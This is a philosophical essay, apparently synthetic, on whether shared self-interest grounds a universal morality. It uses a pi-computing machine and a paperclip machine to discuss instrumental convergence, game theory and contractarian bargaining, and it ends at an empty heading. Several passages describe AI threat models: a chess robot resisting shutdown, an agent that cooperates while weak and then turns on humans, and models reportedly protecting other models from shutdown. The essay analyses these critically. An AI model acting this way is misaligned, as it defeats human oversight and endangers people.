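# Can a universal morality be derived from the shared self-interest of all rational agents?

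## The question and the concepts it needs

A universal morality is a set of norms that applies to every rational agent, whatever its species, culture or aims. Philosophers have looked for its foundation in the will of God, facts about value and the nature of reason. Others look to the agents' own interests. Anything that has goals must last long enough to reach them, needs materials to work with, and can often achieve more with help than alone. So perhaps every agent does best under roughly the same rules, such as keeping agreements and leaving peaceful neighbours alone, and these rules bind all agents because all agents benefit from them. Moral philosophers developed versions of this argument for humans, and AI researchers have since applied it to machines. Machines are a harder test of the argument because an artificial agent need not share any human motives.

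Two machines occupy neighbouring plots of land. One calculates the decimals of pi and has no other aim. The other makes paperclips. The pi machine is short of processors and has iron ore it cannot use, while the paperclip machine has spare processors and is running out of iron. Neither cares what happens to the other. They can trade or ignore each other, or one can attack and take everything, including the metal and silicon the other is made of. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses both goals to illustrate how little an artificial mind might have in common with a human one. A universal morality based on self-interest would have to hold even between two such machines.

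Deriving a universal morality from the shared self-interest of rational agents is hard. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a rational system might get hold of what others own.

### Agents, goals and self-interest

A rational agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions by how well they serve those goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference lecture, defines an intelligent system similarly, and adds that his argument doesn't depend on what the goal is or how the system is designed. Economists define rational choice more exactly. They give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent prefers it, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If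 the pi machine values every digit equally, it will turn down a guaranteed million digits for an even chance of three million, because the gamble is worth 1.5 million on average.

It is less clear whether real agents must come to behave like this. Omohundro argues that they will, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a clever adversary can charge them for every leg. Bostrom replies that an agent who never expects to meet such an adversary loses little from some incoherence in its preferences. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the economists' model but doubts the arguments that any well-optimised agent must fit it.

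An agent needs little more than skill at prediction and planning to be "rational" in this sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that such a man might still be superb at prediction and planning. An argument from self-interest cannot build concern for others into the meaning of "rational", because that would make every rational agent moral by definition and exclude the paperclip machine.

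A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Most people want money instrumentally. Survival is usually both for human beings, though Bostrom notes that a designer could build an agent that places no final value on it at all. (Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it is why he thinks the pi machine could be extremely clever.)

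Here, "self-interest" means the advancement of an agent's own final goals, whatever they are, even if they are entirely unselfish. The term is easily misread because in ordinary speech it means looking after oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) illustrates the difference with two soldiers, one of whom throws himself on a grenade to save the others, while the other pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. If self-interest is the satisfaction of all of one's preferences, both men act in their self-interest, since both do what they most want. If it is one's own welfare, only the second does. In the first, wider sense, someone who wants above all to end a famine pursues self-interest by giving away grain.

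The wide sense of self-interest suits the question because a pi machine's goal is plain, whereas nobody knows what its welfare would consist in. But in this sense, "Every rational agent acts from self-interest" is close to a truism, and we can't infer from it whether agents are kind or cruel. Any moral conclusion has to come from further facts about which goals agents have or what they need to reach them.

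### Instrumental convergence

The two machines share no final goal, yet both want materials and want to avoid being dismantled. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007; published in a 2008 conference volume), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show several such "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom developed this into the general thesis that some instrumental goals are convergent. Reaching them would raise the chances of success for agents with very different final goals, in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have an instrumental reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling any urge to do it.

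Survival comes first on the usual list of shared interests. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If its owners unplug it, it can't win any more games, so it has a reason to stop them even though it attaches no value to its own existence. A program that can copy itself may not need to protect every copy, because only its goal has to survive.

Preserving one's final goals is therefore a convergent goal too. If someone alters the chess robot to care about checkers as well, it will play less chess, which is a loss by its current goal. Resources such as space, time, matter and energy help with nearly any goal, and even a modest goal may set no limit on how much an agent can use. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can spend more and more resources on checking the count, because each check makes success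 slightly more certain and it has no other goal. Self-improvement is useful for a similar reason, since a better method of reasoning improves every later decision, but exceptions are easy to find. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence, and the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock for life.

The rule about preserving goals has an exception that is directly relevant to morality. An agent that others cannot trust will miss profitable deals. Bostrom suggests that it might therefore adopt keeping its commitments as a new final goal and let others verify the change. Omohundro credits a colleague, Carl Shulman, with a grimmer version, in which an agent adds retaliation to its goals, even when retaliating would harm it, and makes this known to deter attack.

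How much follows from convergence is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals with the claim that agents will in fact pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The objection is sound but limited, because it depends on the agent having other final goals, which the paperclip machine lacks.

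Tarsney groups most of the convergent goals together as forms of power. He tests the thesis by asking whether an agent whose final goals were drawn at random would more likely than not pursue a given instrumental goal. He finds some truth in the claim about power, but he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, and in those cases one can't predict the agent's choice without knowing its final goal. Prediction improves for agents with a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

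### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two machines do agree to trade. At midnight each is to leave a sealed container at the border, and neither can look inside the other's until both have gone home. A machine cooperates if it fills its container and defects if it leaves it empty. No court will enforce the deal, and the machines will never meet again.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor tempting two prisoners to confess. The payoffs below are from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, with the pi machine's listed first in each pair. They measure how well each outcome serves each agent's final goal.

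| | Paperclip machine cooperates | Paperclip machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Pi machine cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Pi machine defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the pi machine's neighbour has filled the container, the pi machine gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the neighbour has left the container empty, the pi machine gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so the pi machine does not need to guess what its neighbour will do. In game theory, this means that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The paperclip machine has the same payoffs and also defects, so each machine gets 1 when each could have had 3.

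Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same structure in a swap of caps between two people who each prefer the other's cap. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each has 3, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has nothing and the other has 4. The players need not be selfish, since two relief agencies devoted to different famines can face the same dilemma.

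The machines could also ignore each other. If both get a payoff of 2 whenever either one stays at home, defection no longer dominates, because staying at home is better against a cheat. But filling the container still never gives a higher payoff than leaving it empty, so neither machine, knowing the other is rational, can expect a full one. Both stay at home and get 2, avoiding the worst result but still missing the trade.

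Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the original game a hundred times, and the players did not always defect. John Nash, who read a draft of their report, replied that this was no evidence about what would be rational in a single round. Repetition changes the game because a player can punish cheating in later rounds. In a single round, a rule such as "keep your agreements" would benefit both machines if both followed it, but it gives neither a reason to follow it.

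### Hypothetical and categorical reasons

A hypothetical reason depends on what the agent wants. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's “Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives”*, summarises an example from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A traveller should take a certain train because he is assumed to want to go home, and the advice no longer applies if he does not. The drives have the same form. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives one-line versions, in which, for example, if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and extra resources would improve its chess, then it should get extra resources. A categorical reason applies whatever the agent wants. Kant held that moral requirements are categorical, so a man who has no wish to be honest has as much reason as anyone else to tell the truth.

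In *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, Foot disagrees, separating two things that Kant's followers tend to treat as one: whether a rule applies to someone and whether that person has a reason to obey it. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation. The rule still applies to people who think it silly, and they are rude if they break it, but it does not follow that they have any reason to obey. Foot asks why morality should be different. Calling a thief dishonest is correct whether or not the thief cares, but she thinks those who insist that the thief also has a reason to stop have never shown it. Her view does not reduce morality to prudence, because people also desire the good of others, and someone who wants to relieve suffering has a good hypothetical reason to do so. She compares moral people to volunteers in an army rather than conscripts.

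Bernard Williams made a similar point about reasons in general. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), he argued that reason can motivate people only through a motive they already have.

Brink (1992), in *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*, sets out four claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true: (1) moral requirements apply to agents whatever their aims; (2) moral requirements give agents reasons to act; (3) reasons depend on the agent's aims; and (4) acting for others has no necessary connection to any of the agent's own aims. Foot denies that moral requirements always give agents reasons (2), and Kant denies that reasons depend on aims (3). Someone who argues from shared self-interest accepts both (2) and (3) but disputes (4), and tries to show that every agent, because of what it needs, has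 an aim that treating others decently serves.

### Three senses of "universal"

Much of the disagreement about universal morality comes from an ambiguity in the word "universal". It can mean that a norm applies to every agent, that every agent has a reason to follow it, or that every agent does follow it.

A norm is universal in application if it covers every agent, so that any agent who breaks it has done wrong by its standard. This condition is easy to meet, because anyone can write down a rule for all rational beings. The pi machine would fall under such a rule just as the rude guest falls under the rules of etiquette.

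A norm is universal in reasons if every agent has reason to follow it. These reasons can be hypothetical (dependent on the agent's own aims) rather than categorical. If every possible goal required some resource, for example, every agent would have such a reason to seek it. Instrumental convergence might provide similar reasons to follow moral rules, but it only concerns what is useful for most goals in most situations, and the exceptions may be the agents whose compliance matters most. A reason can also be outweighed, as when an agent has some reason to keep a promise but a stronger reason to break it.

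A norm is universal in conduct if every agent will follow it. An agent can have reason to follow a norm and still fail to by mistake. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to make fewer of these mistakes, because they are more likely to see what serves their goals. But they will also notice sooner when their reasons change. Bostrom describes an agent that cooperates with humans because this lets it calculate more digits of pi, and that turns on them as soon as it expects to calculate more by destroying them.

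## The claim that every intelligence will find ethics useful

Bostrom's pi machine turns on humans as soon as it expects to do better without them. Several AI researchers think this would nearly always be a mistake, and that more intelligent agents will see why more clearly. In their view, treating others decently is useful to anything that has goals, whatever the goals are. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

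1. Whatever its final goal, an agent is more likely to reach it if the agent survives, has resources and is free to act.
2. Every agent lives among others that can help it or get in its way.
3. In the long run, an agent gets more by cooperating with them than by fighting them.
4. Cooperation lasts only where agents follow certain norms, such as keeping agreements and not stealing, and where those who break the norms lose more than they gain.
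5. An agent has reason to do whatever best serves its final goals.
6. Therefore, every agent has reason to follow those norms.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, so they could be true of some agents and false of others. Instrumental convergence supports the claim about survival and resources, apart from the exceptions. Humans live among others who can hinder them, but an AI much stronger than everyone else might not. Premise 5, that reasons depend on aims, is a philosophical claim that Foot defended and Kant rejected. The conclusion follows only if the empirical premises hold for every agent all of the time. If cooperation benefits most agents on most days, the argument shows only that most agents have reason to follow the norms on most days.

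The last part of premise 4 is easy to overlook. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both machines would gain from a rule of keeping agreements, and neither has a reason to keep it. So it isn't enough that everyone benefits from having norms. Each agent must also do worse by breaking them, and punishment or a bad reputation could make sure of that. (The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational agents would keep their agreements even when cheating pays more.)

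### Ethics as an attractor

In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, the AI researcher Mark Waser (2008) proposed a foundation for ethics that is an attractor for intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from nearby states, so agents who start with quite different habits should drift towards this foundation. Waser was answering Omohundro, who had warned that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably pursue resources the way human sociopaths do. Waser offered humanity as a counterexample. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) argues that any agent with enough foresight will realise that ignoring others works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches."

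Waser also reduced the reasoning to three first-person steps. I want what I want. I am a social creature, and my community best advances its members' goals if they behave ethically and punish those who don't, even if only by refusing to help. So I will behave ethically, to get help and avoid interference. Punishment gives each agent a self-interested reason to keep rules that benefit everybody, which the prisoner's dilemma lacked. But the second step assumes that the agent needs others, which is true of humans but may not be true of a machine that can repair itself and build its own power stations.

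Waser's proposed rule goes well beyond this argument. It requires every agent to maximise the number and diversity of conscious and willed goals that are fulfilled, and to count other agents' goals equally with its own. An agent that helps others in order to get help has reason to do so only as far as helping serves its own goals. The three steps would not lead the paperclip machine to care about decimals of pi as much as it cares about paperclips.

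Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, made the idea of an attractor more exact in *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008). He counts a code of behaviour as an ethics only if the agent could do without it, believes that it benefits others, and knows that it would act differently without the code. He finds it plausible that a society which almost has an ethics in this sense will develop one, as long as its members have roughly equal abilities. There may be other attractors, so a society that starts somewhere else might settle into something much worse.

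Goertzel expected that where abilities are very unequal, the strong would treat one another ethically, as would the weak, but the strong would exploit the weak. In human societies an oppressed class can revolt, because its members are by nature as capable as their masters. Waser replied that slavery ended because it was less profitable in the long run than cooperation, not because the slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that the slaves had never been drastically less capable than their owners. That seems right, so we can learn little from slavery about a society in which some members are far more capable than others.

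Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised a similar objection to Waser in 2010, asking what would happen if an AI were so powerful that humans could not threaten it. Waser answered that many diverse minds do better together than a single immense one, so the drive to be sociable will eventually prevail even in an AI that nobody can constrain. This answer bases cooperation on the usefulness of other minds instead of the fear of retaliation. But an AI that wanted diverse minds around it could build new ones instead of keeping the existing ones.

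Waser also admits that few people share his confidence, and that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wants designers to give AIs moral emotions that the AIs cannot modify, just as humans cannot switch off guilt and shame. One built-in rule would be that no AI wants to be without equals, which would help make premise 2 true by design. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on the designers, whereas the original argument relied on the agent's own intelligence.

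His proposed measure of morality is more promising. It scores an action by its effect on other individuals' survival, efficiency, self-improvement and other convergent goals. By this measure, the pi machine could help its neighbour without knowing what a paperclip is. Whether it would have any reason to help is a separate question, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares later studied in a mathematical model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the model in *New paper* (2015).

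### Gains from trade and long lives

J. Storrs Hall gave the argument an economic form in his book *Beyond AI* (2007). In the chapter *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he starts from the claim that any goal implies self-interest, which seems to count against his argument. He reasons that two agents who could both use a resource will each prefer to use it for their own purposes unless their goals are identical. This holds even if both are instructed to seek the good of humanity, since they may understand the good differently.

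Hall thinks AIs will profit from trading with humans however productive the AIs become, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all of them. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make on your own, so you gain half an hour even though you are better than Joe at both jobs. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours.

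The argument from comparative advantage compares trading with working alone, and leaves out stealing. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with more extreme numbers. A human uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the human put into one. If it could take that energy safely, it would gain far more than by trading. Comparative advantage therefore supports premise 3 only where something else already deters theft.

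Hall's figures on national wealth are better evidence that theft is expensive among humans. He cites a World Bank survey from 2006, in which the average person in a high-income country had $439,063 of wealth. Natural resources made up 2% of this, and $353,339 was intangible wealth, such as people's skills and institutions like the rule of law. In low-income countries the average was $7,532, and natural resources made up 26%. Someone who plundered a rich country and wrecked its institutions would destroy most of its wealth. But whether this matters to the plunderer depends on what they want. A paperclip machine that can run its own factories would have little use for human skills or courts, and the country's iron would be just as useful to it after the institutions were destroyed.

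In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall links intelligence to ethics through foresight. He describes early chess programs that looked only a move or so ahead and would take a pawn with the queen even when this meant losing the queen on the next move. He thinks lying, cheating and stealing are errors of the same kind, because they benefit the agent only in the very short term. An AI with no natural lifespan has more future to lose, and can't expect to die before anyone finds out what it did.

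But looking further ahead can also make an agent more dangerous. Because Bostrom's pi machine can plan, it behaves well while it is weak. A long future also makes a permanent seizure of resources more valuable, since the agent will have longer to use them. Hall describes slavery as a stable form of society for many centuries, so it can take a very long time for exploitation to stop being advantageous. He also notes that AIs may differ in ability much more than humans do, especially if an early lead helps them acquire resources, and that this could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours, which limits Goertzel's optimism as well as his own.

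### Versions from 2025 and 2026

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the journalist Andréa Morris (2025) tries to repair the argument by disputing that conflict is natural to intelligence. Humans are heterotrophs, organisms that have to consume other living things. Morris thinks this history has biased humans towards competition in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and that they pass the bias on to AI when they design and train it. Morris argues that an AI without this bias would find that diplomacy serves its long-term interests better. Beyond a certain level of intelligence, Morris also argues, humans can no longer impose their values on an AI and will have to negotiate with it, on the basis of convergent goals that neither side can reach without the other.

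Negotiation may well become necessary, but diet is a poor explanation of conflict. Omohundro derived competition for resources from having a goal, so his argument applies equally to agents that do not eat. Trees live on light, water and minerals, and they still compete for light by shading one another.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, changes what counts as self-interest. According to Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, a rational agent should add up the wellbeing of everyone, weighting each individual by their connectedness to the agent:

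*S* = Σ *c* · *w*

Here *w* is an individual's wellbeing, and *c* is roughly the share of the agent's own memories, values and history that the individual carries. Anything that many others also carry counts for less. An egoist sets *c* to 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie between these two, so that a parent who saves a child is serving an extended self.

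In Hendrycks's account, morality sustains cooperation with strangers, who score low on connectedness. Rules survive if others have some reason to endorse them. Other people have no reason to endorse "Everyone should help me," but they do have reason to endorse a symmetrical rule like the Golden Rule. Courts can enforce promises to some extent, but they would soon be overwhelmed if they had to punish every lie, so people enforce honesty through praise and blame. Losing standing or feeling guilty makes agents worse off by their own measure. This is a good account of how norms gain force among agents who care about wellbeing.

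The paperclip machine doesn't care about anyone's wellbeing, including its own, so the account leaves it out. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will converge on caring about connected wellbeing, because a system that is competent over long periods needs coherent priorities and some concern for whatever carries its aims forward. But the paperclip machine already has both. It tries to keep running because that produces more paperclips. Hendrycks also points to experiments in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Those models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up human attitudes rather than discovered what every intelligence needs. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes a similar case for benevolent AI but explicitly restricts its prediction to systems descended from large language models, on the expectation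 that they will carry human values.

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that some norms are simple enough for almost any civilisation to work out. His main example is the norm against stealing. Any group needs its members' plans and resources to be fairly stable, and a group that openly approved of stealing would have to spend much of its effort guarding against theft. Critch also holds that nearly any agent benefits from being seen as a reliable partner. But he distinguishes recognising a norm from following it. A civilisation that plunders its neighbours could know that most other civilisations would call this bad and still do it.

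*Against Coercion* (2026) states that any sufficiently intelligent *social* being in a society where cooperation remains mutually beneficial is likely to adopt certain norms, because they are stable strategies for cooperation and survival. This is much easier to accept than Waser's original claim, but it is also much weaker, because it assumes premises 2 and 3 instead of arguing that they hold for every intelligence.

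### Turning shared means into final goals

Waser and Hall accept each agent's final goals and argue that ethics serves them. In 2008 Roko Mijic, a writer on transhumanism, made the more radical proposal of changing those goals. He argued that if a large majority of possible agents would pursue something as a means, everyone ought to value it for its own sake. He called such things "universal instrumental values" and gave creativity as an example. They appealed to him because they seemed more objective than the usual human goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, which may only reflect how humans happened to evolve.

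Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, replied that nothing is universal in this sense, because for any action there is a possible mind whose only goal is never to do it. The claim could be limited to a large majority of minds, but that would require deciding how much weight to give each kind of mind.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Roko's proposal ignores what means are for. Driving is useful for buying chocolate or getting to a dinner party, and almost any agent will find it useful to travel. Roko's proposal therefore implies that we should value travel for its own sake and drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had overlooked this because he had only considered instrumental values that humans find attractive. One reader added that most agents would find it useful to destroy every agent with different goals, and that this doesn't make it right. Another replied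 that wiping out one's rivals usually isn't worth it. That may be so, but then the case against killing them fails whenever the killer would gain more than it lost.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether the proposal is any more objective than its rivals. "How many agents do this?" has a single correct answer once we fix how to weight the different minds, but so does "How much health is there in this region?" once we define health precisely. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 times 13, and everyone else can check the arithmetic and agree without caring about the heap. In the same way, the paperclip machine could accept that most agents find travel useful without seeing any reason to start valuing it.

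Roko objected that Yudkowsky had set an impossible standard. If a moral theory had to convince every possible mind, no theory could be right, because anyone can write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. The objection is fair and limits what Yudkowsky's argument can show. A norm can apply to an agent that rejects it, so minds that can't be persuaded don't rule out a universal morality. But after thinking it over, Roko agreed that Yudkowsky's criticism was largely correct. Finding a value compelling because it is universal is itself a preference that an agent can lack.

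Shulman had already raised a different objection, to Roko's suggestion that if most agents need the same means, a very large collection of them will agree about the right thing to do. Shulman asked him to imagine one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Both want power, but each wants it for agents who share its goal, and would accept less power in the world overall if that helped its side. Roko explained that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. Considered that way, both agents conclude "I should get more power", but they don't agree, because "I" refers to a different agent in each case.

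Two runners who both want to win a race have similar desires, which is why they can't both get what they want. A common end is a single outcome that everyone wants, such as the end of an epidemic, whoever brings it about. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how people with different private goals can all gain by shifting resources to something that each of them values, no matter who pays for it. But if their values have nothing in common, they have nothing to fund together. They may all want resources, but each wants them for something different.

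The two machines can still make a deal without a shared goal. Neither wants to be taken apart, so each could promise to leave the other alone, even if it doesn't care whether the other survives. The objections to Roko don't defeat this part of Waser's and Hall's argument. But the deal has to leave each machine better off than it would be without one, which depends on what it could take by force.

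## Morality as a bargain between self-interested agents

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines people living without a government. They are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Everyone has a right to everything, so nobody can count on keeping anything. All of them would be better off at peace, and Hobbes works out the rules they would have to follow to get it. He calls these rules laws of nature, though he admits that they are really theorems about what keeps people alive. His argument led to contractarianism, the view that moral norms are the rules self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage.

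The rules resemble ordinary morality. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a later chapter of the book, Hobbes tells people to keep their covenants (agreements), show gratitude for gifts, pardon those who repent, and claim no right that they would refuse to everyone else. Keeping covenants matters most, because without it people are still at war. Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant. The rules always oblige us to want peace, but they oblige us to act on them only when we can rely on others to do the same. Somebody who kept every promise among people who kept none would "make himself a prey to others". Hobbes's remedy is a government strong enough to ensure that people lose more than they gain by cheating.

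### The Foole and the sensible knave

Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole raise the obvious objection. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that "injustice" is the right word for breaking them. He asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it benefits him, especially when the gain would free him from fearing anyone else's power. His example is a man who takes a kingdom by violence.

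In reply, Hobbes sets aside promises where neither side has any security, since he doesn't count those as covenants. The Foole's challenge concerns cases where a power exists to enforce the agreement, or where the other party has already done its part. The trade between the two machines is a case of the second kind, because the neighbour has already filled its container and gone home. Hobbes thinks it is still unreasonable to cheat. He judges a choice by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless act that happens to turn out well was still reckless. Nobody can survive a state of war without allies, he argues, and people who think it reasonable to deceive those who help them can get into an alliance only if its members misjudge them. It would be foolish to stake one's life on other people's mistakes. He also thinks it unreasonable to seize a kingdom by rebellion, because a rebel should expect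 to fail, and others would learn from a successful rebellion how to do the same.

This reply works well against someone who cheats openly and needs friends. But Hobbes describes a man who "declares" that he thinks deceit reasonable, and a cheat can keep quiet. The reply also depends on the rough equality that Hobbes started from. Hobbes answers that even if people are unequal by nature, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so we must treat them as equals. But their refusal matters only to someone who needs peace with them, and an AI as powerful as the one Fox and Shulman imagined would not need it.

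A century later, David Hume takes up the quiet cheat in the *Conclusion* to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He asks what use a theory of morals could be unless it shows that every duty it recommends is in each person's true interest. He thinks kindness and good manners pass this test easily, because they make life pleasant for the person who has them. Justice is harder to defend this way. A "sensible knave" can agree that society couldn't exist without respect for property and that honesty is a good general policy, but still make an exception whenever one dishonest act would add a good deal to his fortune and do society no noticeable harm.

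Hume admits that anyone who thinks the knave needs an answer will have trouble finding a convincing one. He points out that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to greater temptations and permanently lose other people's trust. Even those who are never caught, he says, have traded their good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws". *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether this answer is fully satisfactory. It clearly doesn't work for every rational agent, since the paperclip machine has no peace of mind to lose and doesn't consider paperclips worthless. Hume wasn't trying to persuade such an agent. He based morals on a feeling of humanity that he took all human beings to share.

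### Gauthier's project

David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole and the knave without relying on police or feelings. He opens *Morals by Agreement* (1986) with a slightly altered version of Hume's question, asking what use a theory of morals is unless all its duties are "truly endorsed in each individual's reason" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*). The agents in his theory take no interest in one another's interests, and they know exactly who they are and what they have. The people in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by contrast, choose principles without knowing their own place in society, so they have to think about everyone's.

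Gauthier begins by describing a perfectly competitive market, which could do without morality. In such a market, every good has a single owner, everyone knows the prices, and no deal affects a bystander. Economists have shown that when traders there each pursue their own gain, the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no change could make one of them better off without making another worse off. According to *Morals by Convention*, a doctoral thesis on Gauthier's theory, he calls this market a "morally free zone" and doesn't claim that it exists. In real life, if I build a road to my house, my neighbour can drive on it without paying for it. We might each wait for the other to build it, and end up with no road.

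On this view, morality is needed where markets fail and agents could do better by acting together. They must agree on terms, and each must have a reason to keep to them afterwards. Hobbes relied on the government to provide that reason. Gauthier wants rational agents to comply of their own accord, which would save them the cost of a government and also cover dealings that no government can monitor.

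### The terms of the bargain

Suppose the two machines can build a plant together that neither could build alone. If the plant ran all year for the pi machine, the pi machine would get a payoff of 100. If it ran all year for the paperclip machine, the paperclip machine would get 40, measured on its own scale. They can divide the year however they like, so the possible agreements all lie on the line

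*x*/100 + *y*/40 = 1

where *x* is the pi machine's payoff and *y* is the paperclip machine's. If the talks fail, they don't build the plant and both get 0. This is their disagreement point, meaning what each party gets without a bargain.

It might seem fair to give both the same number of units, but the two scales have nothing to do with each other, and nobody can say how many decimals of pi are worth one paperclip. Gauthier gets around this by measuring what each party gives up as a share of what it could have gained. Each begins by claiming the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. Here the claims are 100 and 40. They can't both have the plant all year, so at least one has to give way. A party's relative concession is

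(claim − settlement) / (claim − disagreement payoff)

A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets its whole claim and 1 if it ends up no better off than without a deal. The units cancel, so the scale each party uses doesn't matter.

Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, selects the settlement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the idea is that bargainers compare what they are giving up with what the others are giving up, and accept if the comparison seems reasonable. Since they are equally rational, none can expect others to make a concession that it would refuse to make itself.

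If both machines make the same relative concession *c*, the pi machine gets 100(1 − *c*) and the paperclip machine gets 40(1 − *c*). Putting these into the equation for the line gives 2(1 − *c*) = 1, so *c* is one half. Each machine then has the plant for half the year, which gives the pi machine 50 and the paperclip machine 20. Any other division of the year would make one of them concede more than half.

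The rule assumes that the parties care only about their own payoffs. Donald Hubin argued in 1991 that real people, who do care about others, may not be willing to comply with a bargain worked out for people who don't. But Susan Dimock argued in 1999 that if the bargain includes concern for others, people can be exploited for their kindness, because someone who wants the other side to do well will settle for less. Dimock thought this especially serious for women, because many cultures train girls to put other people's well-being before their own.

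### Why the starting point matters

Now suppose that the pi machine was raiding its neighbour before the talks and can get 50 by raiding if they fail. The disagreement point becomes (50, 0). The pi machine still claims 100, but the paperclip machine can claim only 20, because anything more would leave the pi machine with less than it gets from raiding. The raids would presumably damage the paperclip machine too, but counting that damage would only make its share smaller.

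With a relative concession of *c* each, the pi machine gets 100 − 50*c* and the paperclip machine gets 20 − 20*c*. The point on the line is again at *c* = 1/2, but the payoffs are now 75 and 10. Each machine has still conceded half of what it stood to gain, but the raider now has the plant for three-quarters of the year. Any agent that expected to bargain under this rule would have a reason to raid as much as it could beforehand.

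Gauthier therefore restricts how the parties may have reached their starting point. He calls this the Lockean proviso, after John Locke, who thought that people could take land for themselves if they left enough for others. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes Gauthier's version, which forbids making others worse off unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Making others worse off here means leaving them worse off than they would have been in one's absence. I don't make a drowning man worse off by walking past him, because he would have drowned without me, but I would by pushing him in. So the pi machine may refuse to sell its ore, but it may not raid. The two machines must ignore the raids and bargain from (0, 0), which gives them 50 and 20.

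Gauthier argues that the raider should agree to this because people don't keep agreements that others forced on them. The paperclip machine accepts a payoff of 10 only to stop the raids. Once they have stopped, it has no reason to keep running the plant for its neighbour nine months of the year. A raider who wants a willing partner has to offer terms that the partner would have accepted without the raids.

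But the pi machine could start raiding again, and if its neighbour knows this, the threat that produced the bargain will also enforce it. The proviso can do little here. On the fair terms the pi machine gets 50, which is exactly what it gets from raiding. If raiding brought in 51, the pi machine would do better to refuse the fair terms and keep raiding. Self-interest supports the proviso only where fair cooperation gives a would-be raider more than force does.

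### Constrained and straightforward maximisers

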